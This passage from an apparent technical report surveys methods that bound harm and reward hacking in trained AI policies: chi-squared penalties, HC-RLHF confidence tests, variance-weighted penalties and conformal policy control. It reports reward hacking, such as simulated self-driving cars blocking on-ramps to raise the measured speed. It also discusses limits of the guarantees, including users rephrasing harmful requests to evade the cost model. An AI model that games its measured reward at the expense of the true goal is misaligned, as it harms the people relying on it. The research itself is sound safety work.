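The quantilizer's bound limits harm but doesn't guarantee any benefit. Laidlaw and colleagues derive a lower bound on the true reward. This requires some knowledge of how good the measured reward is, so they assume that it has a correlation r above zero with the true reward across the states and actions that the baseline visits. They define reward hacking as when a policy trained on the measured reward gets less true reward than the baseline. In this report's terms, such a policy misses an expected floor with ρ = 1 and no slack.

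Express each policy's gain over the baseline in standard deviations of the reward under the baseline. The bound is then

true gain ≥ (1/r) · (measured gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)).

The chi-squared divergence, χ², is another measure of distance from the baseline. To compute it, we divide the learned policy's frequency for each state and action by the baseline's, average this ratio over the learned policy's own states and actions, and subtract 1.

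The measured reward, in standard deviations, equals r times the true reward plus an error that is uncorrelated with the true reward under the baseline and has variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a policy can gain at most √((1 − r²) · χ²) in measured reward by exploiting this error. Any further gain must come from the true reward, which gives the bound.

At r = 0.8, a measured gain of 0.4 with χ² = 0.25 guarantees a true gain of at least (0.4 − 0.3) / 0.8 = 0.125. A larger measured gain of 0.5 with χ² = 1 guarantees only −0.125, so the policy may be worse than the baseline. The measured gain cannot exceed √χ², so a positive guarantee is hard to get when the correlation is weak. At r = 0.3, the bound is positive only if the measured gain is above 95 percent of that maximum.

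The bound applies to the average true reward, and it is certain to hold if the assumptions are true. The policy must never enter a state or take an action that the baseline never would. The operator also needs a value for r, which requires measuring the true reward on the baseline's behaviour, for example through careful human ratings.

Penalising χ² restrains rare behaviour far more strongly than KL does. Raising the probability of a harm from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 gives a χ² of 0.98 but a KL divergence of 0.036. The bound also compares how often the policies reach each situation, rather than how they act once there. In a simulation of insulin treatment, a policy that usually gave slightly less insulin than the baseline looked similar step by step, but the patient's blood sugar drifted far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty based only on step-by-step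 differences can guarantee true reward in general. For a chatbot that gives a single response, the two comparisons are the same.

They tested the penalties in five settings. Each figure below is the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better.

| Setting | Baseline | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
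| Pandemic measures | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin treatment (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot (RLHF) | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, training on the measured reward did worse than the baseline every time. In the traffic simulation, where the measured reward was average speed, self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps so that cars already on the highway could go faster. The χ² penalty beat the baseline in all five settings, and by a wide margin for insulin treatment. But these results use the best penalty strength for each method, which an operator can't identify without measuring the true reward. In the chatbot test, the "true" reward was the score of a larger reward model. The method also estimates χ² with a neural network, so the proof doesn't strictly cover the trained policies.

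### Testing a learned harm score before release

Chittepu and colleagues limit harm directly. Their method, HC-RLHF, uses two learned scores, a reward for helpfulness and a cost for harmfulness. They aim to find the model with the highest average reward among those whose average cost is at most a threshold τ.

Like *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, HC-RLHF uses one part of the data to find a candidate and the rest to test it. It trains the candidate with a KL penalty and uses a Lagrange multiplier to limit the average cost plus a multiple of the standard deviation. The added multiple makes the limit deliberately pessimistic, so that the candidate is more likely to pass the test.

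The candidate then responds to the test prompts, and the method computes an upper confidence bound on its average cost:

mean + t · (standard deviation) / √n,

where n is the number of test prompts and t comes from Student's t-distribution. The candidate passes if this bound is at most τ. Otherwise, the method returns "No Solution Found". With a mean of −0.1, a standard deviation of 3, τ = 0 and a permitted failure probability of δ = 0.1, the bound is −0.04 with 4,000 prompts, so the candidate passes. With 400 prompts it is 0.09, and the same candidate fails. (The printed algorithm compares the bound with zero instead of τ, which gives the wrong test unless τ is zero.)

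With probability at least 1 − δ, the method is guaranteed not to return a model whose average learned cost exceeds τ. The proof assumes that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. It also assumes that the sample mean follows a normal distribution, which is reasonable with thousands of prompts. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that users may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection, which would weaken the guarantee.

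The guarantee limits only the average cost predicted by the cost model, so it doesn't cover single responses. It also doesn't cover true harm, because the cost model may be wrong.

The threshold also has no fixed meaning. The cost model learns from comparisons between responses to the same prompt, and adding 10 to every cost would leave the comparisons unchanged. An earlier method, Safe RLHF, added training terms that pushed the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless ones below it, but HC-RLHF leaves these terms out. Testing the difference in cost between the trained model and the reference model on the same prompts would avoid this problem, because any constant added to every cost cancels out.

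Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017) used such a relative test when they introduced this framework in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*. They simulated insulin treatment and required, with high probability, that a new policy not increase dangerously low blood sugar compared with the old one. In 200 trials, their method never returned a policy that did. They defined harm with a medical measurement rather than a learned score, so the guarantee in that simulation applied to the harm itself. But they note that the framework can't prevent harms the user never considered.

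Chittepu and colleagues ran HC-RLHF 30 times on a small model with δ = 0.1. Every candidate passed the test, and none had an average cost above the threshold on a large separate dataset. Zero failures in 30 runs is just enough to conclude, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below 10 percent. In another experiment, they compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF at five thresholds, with one run each. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

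GPT-4 also compared the two models' responses to 100 new prompts. It judged the HC-RLHF model's response less harmful than the reference model's on 85 prompts and more harmful on 7. The HC-RLHF model was clearly better on average, but a floor requiring it to be no more harmful than the reference model on every prompt would have failed on those 7.

### Larger penalties where the reward is uncertain

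An ordinary KL penalty treats all responses alike, even though the reward model may be confident about some and little better than guessing on others. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and found that they often gave the same response very different scores. Their method uses the variance of these scores, σ², as the weight of the penalty. For each response, training maximises

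R̂ − σ² · log(P(y) / P_ref(y)).

The penalty for making a response ten times as likely is then 0.23 if σ² is 0.1, but 9.2 if σ² is 4. The policy can move quickly towards responses that the reward models score similarly, while responses they score differently stay near their reference probabilities.

Banerjee and colleagues prove that their policy is no more likely than an ordinary one to earn less true reward than the reference policy. The theorem only compares the two policies, so if the ordinary one has a 40 percent chance of falling below the reference, the new one could still have a 39 percent chance. The theorem uses a simpler measure of distance than KL and assumes that the reward model's errors are independent, average out to zero and have a known variance. If ten reward models all wrongly score long answers higher, the variance between their scores is small, and the method treats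 those scores as reliable. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that averaging n reward models reduces the loss from random errors in proportion to 1/√n, but averaging does not remove a shared bias either.

Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 policies with each method for each combination of language model and reward source, and measured how often the result was no better than the reference.

| Language model | Source of rewards | Ordinary penalty | Penalty weighted by variance |
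|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Ten reward models | 29% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 48% | 41% |
| Mistral-7B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36% | 7% |
| Mistral-7B | DeepSeek-V3 | 18% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 29% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 39% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 24% |

The risk fell in every row, and average reward stayed about the same. Four of the reductions are large, and the other three are between 5 and 7 percentage points. Banerjee and colleagues report those three as statistically significant, but chance could easily produce differences of that size with 80 policies per method. A risk of up to 41 percent remains, which is far from a guaranteed minimum utility.

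The tests also suit the theory unusually well. In all but the first row, a language model gave each response a range of scores. Training used a random score from this range, and the evaluation took the midpoint as the true reward, so the errors averaged to zero by design. For GPT-2, the true reward was the score of a larger model. None of these figures directly measures how often people would prefer the reference.

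### Restraining a trained model with a safe one

Conformal policy control leaves the trained policy as it is and filters its outputs. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start with a safe policy, whose average loss is known to be at most α, and a second policy that somebody has trained for reward by any method. The loss might be 1 if an answer contains a false claim and 0 otherwise. Their combined policy gives each response a probability proportional to

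min(P_trained(y), k · P_safe(y)).

The cap k limits how far the combined policy can depart from the safe one. A very small k gives back the safe policy, and a very large k gives the trained one.

To draw from the combined policy, a program can use rejection sampling. It draws a response from the trained policy and accepts it with probability k · P_safe(y) / P_trained(y), or always if this ratio is above 1. After a rejection, it draws again. Here is an example with three possible responses and k = 2:

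| Response | Safe policy | Trained policy | Chance of acceptance | Combined policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.19 |
| B | 0.39 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.77 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The trained policy gives response C half of the time, perhaps because the reward model overrates it. The filter reduces this to 4 percent and accepts every draw of response B. The program accepts 52 percent of its draws overall, so each response takes about two draws on average. No response is more than 2/0.52, or 3.8, times as likely as under the safe policy. By the same argument as for quantilizers, the expected amount of any harm, even one that nobody measured, is at most 3.8 times the amount expected under the safe policy.

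The method chooses k from recorded losses of the safe policy. It estimates the combined policy's risk as an average of these losses, importance-weighted as described earlier. As a precaution, it adds one imaginary record with the highest possible loss and the largest plausible weight. Then it raises k step by step and stops before this average exceeds α.

Suppose 3 of 99 recorded answers contain a false claim and α is 0.1. At a very small k, all the weights are equal, and the cautious estimate is (3 + 1)/100 = 0.04. At a higher k, the three bad answers and the imaginary record might each have a weight of 2 and the other answers 0.95, which gives 0.08. At a still higher k, the weights might be 4 and 0.9, which gives 0.16. This exceeds α, so the method keeps the previous k.

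Prinster and colleagues prove that, if losses lie between 0 and 1,

expected loss ≤ α + max(α, 1 − α) · ε,

where ε is the average relative change in k when one record is replaced by another. With α = 0.1 and ε = 0.02, the bound is 0.118. The proof requires exact weights, while the practical version approximates them. It also assumes that the kinds of prompts don't change.

The guarantee bounds the risk averaged over both the prompts and the random choice of records, and it has no separate failure probability δ. An operator with unlucky records could therefore deploy a policy whose risk is well above the bound. Prinster and colleagues add that the guarantee is less informative about whether a particular response to a particular prompt is safe.

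The bound limits actual false claims if experts have checked the safe policy's answers for them, but it limits only a cost model's score if that model supplied the losses. Bounding very rare harms takes a lot of data in either case. With n real records and equal weights, the imaginary record alone adds 1/(n + 1) to the estimate, so a limit of 1 in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 real records.

In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences that imitate the structure of a protein design problem. An exact test determined whether each sequence was feasible, and infeasible sequences had a loss of 1. Without control, the share of infeasible sequences quickly rose above 80 percent. The method controlled this share, and with limits above 60 percent, it found slightly better sequences than the uncontrolled model, probably because it wasted fewer attempts. In a second experiment, a program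 chose which data to learn from in each of three datasets. The method kept violations at the target of 20 percent while prediction errors fell.

Prinster and colleagues also tested a related technique on medical answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo. The technique removes claims whose confidence score is below a threshold, rather than changing how the model writes. The share of false claims in what was left stayed at or below the chosen limit, and the technique kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives.
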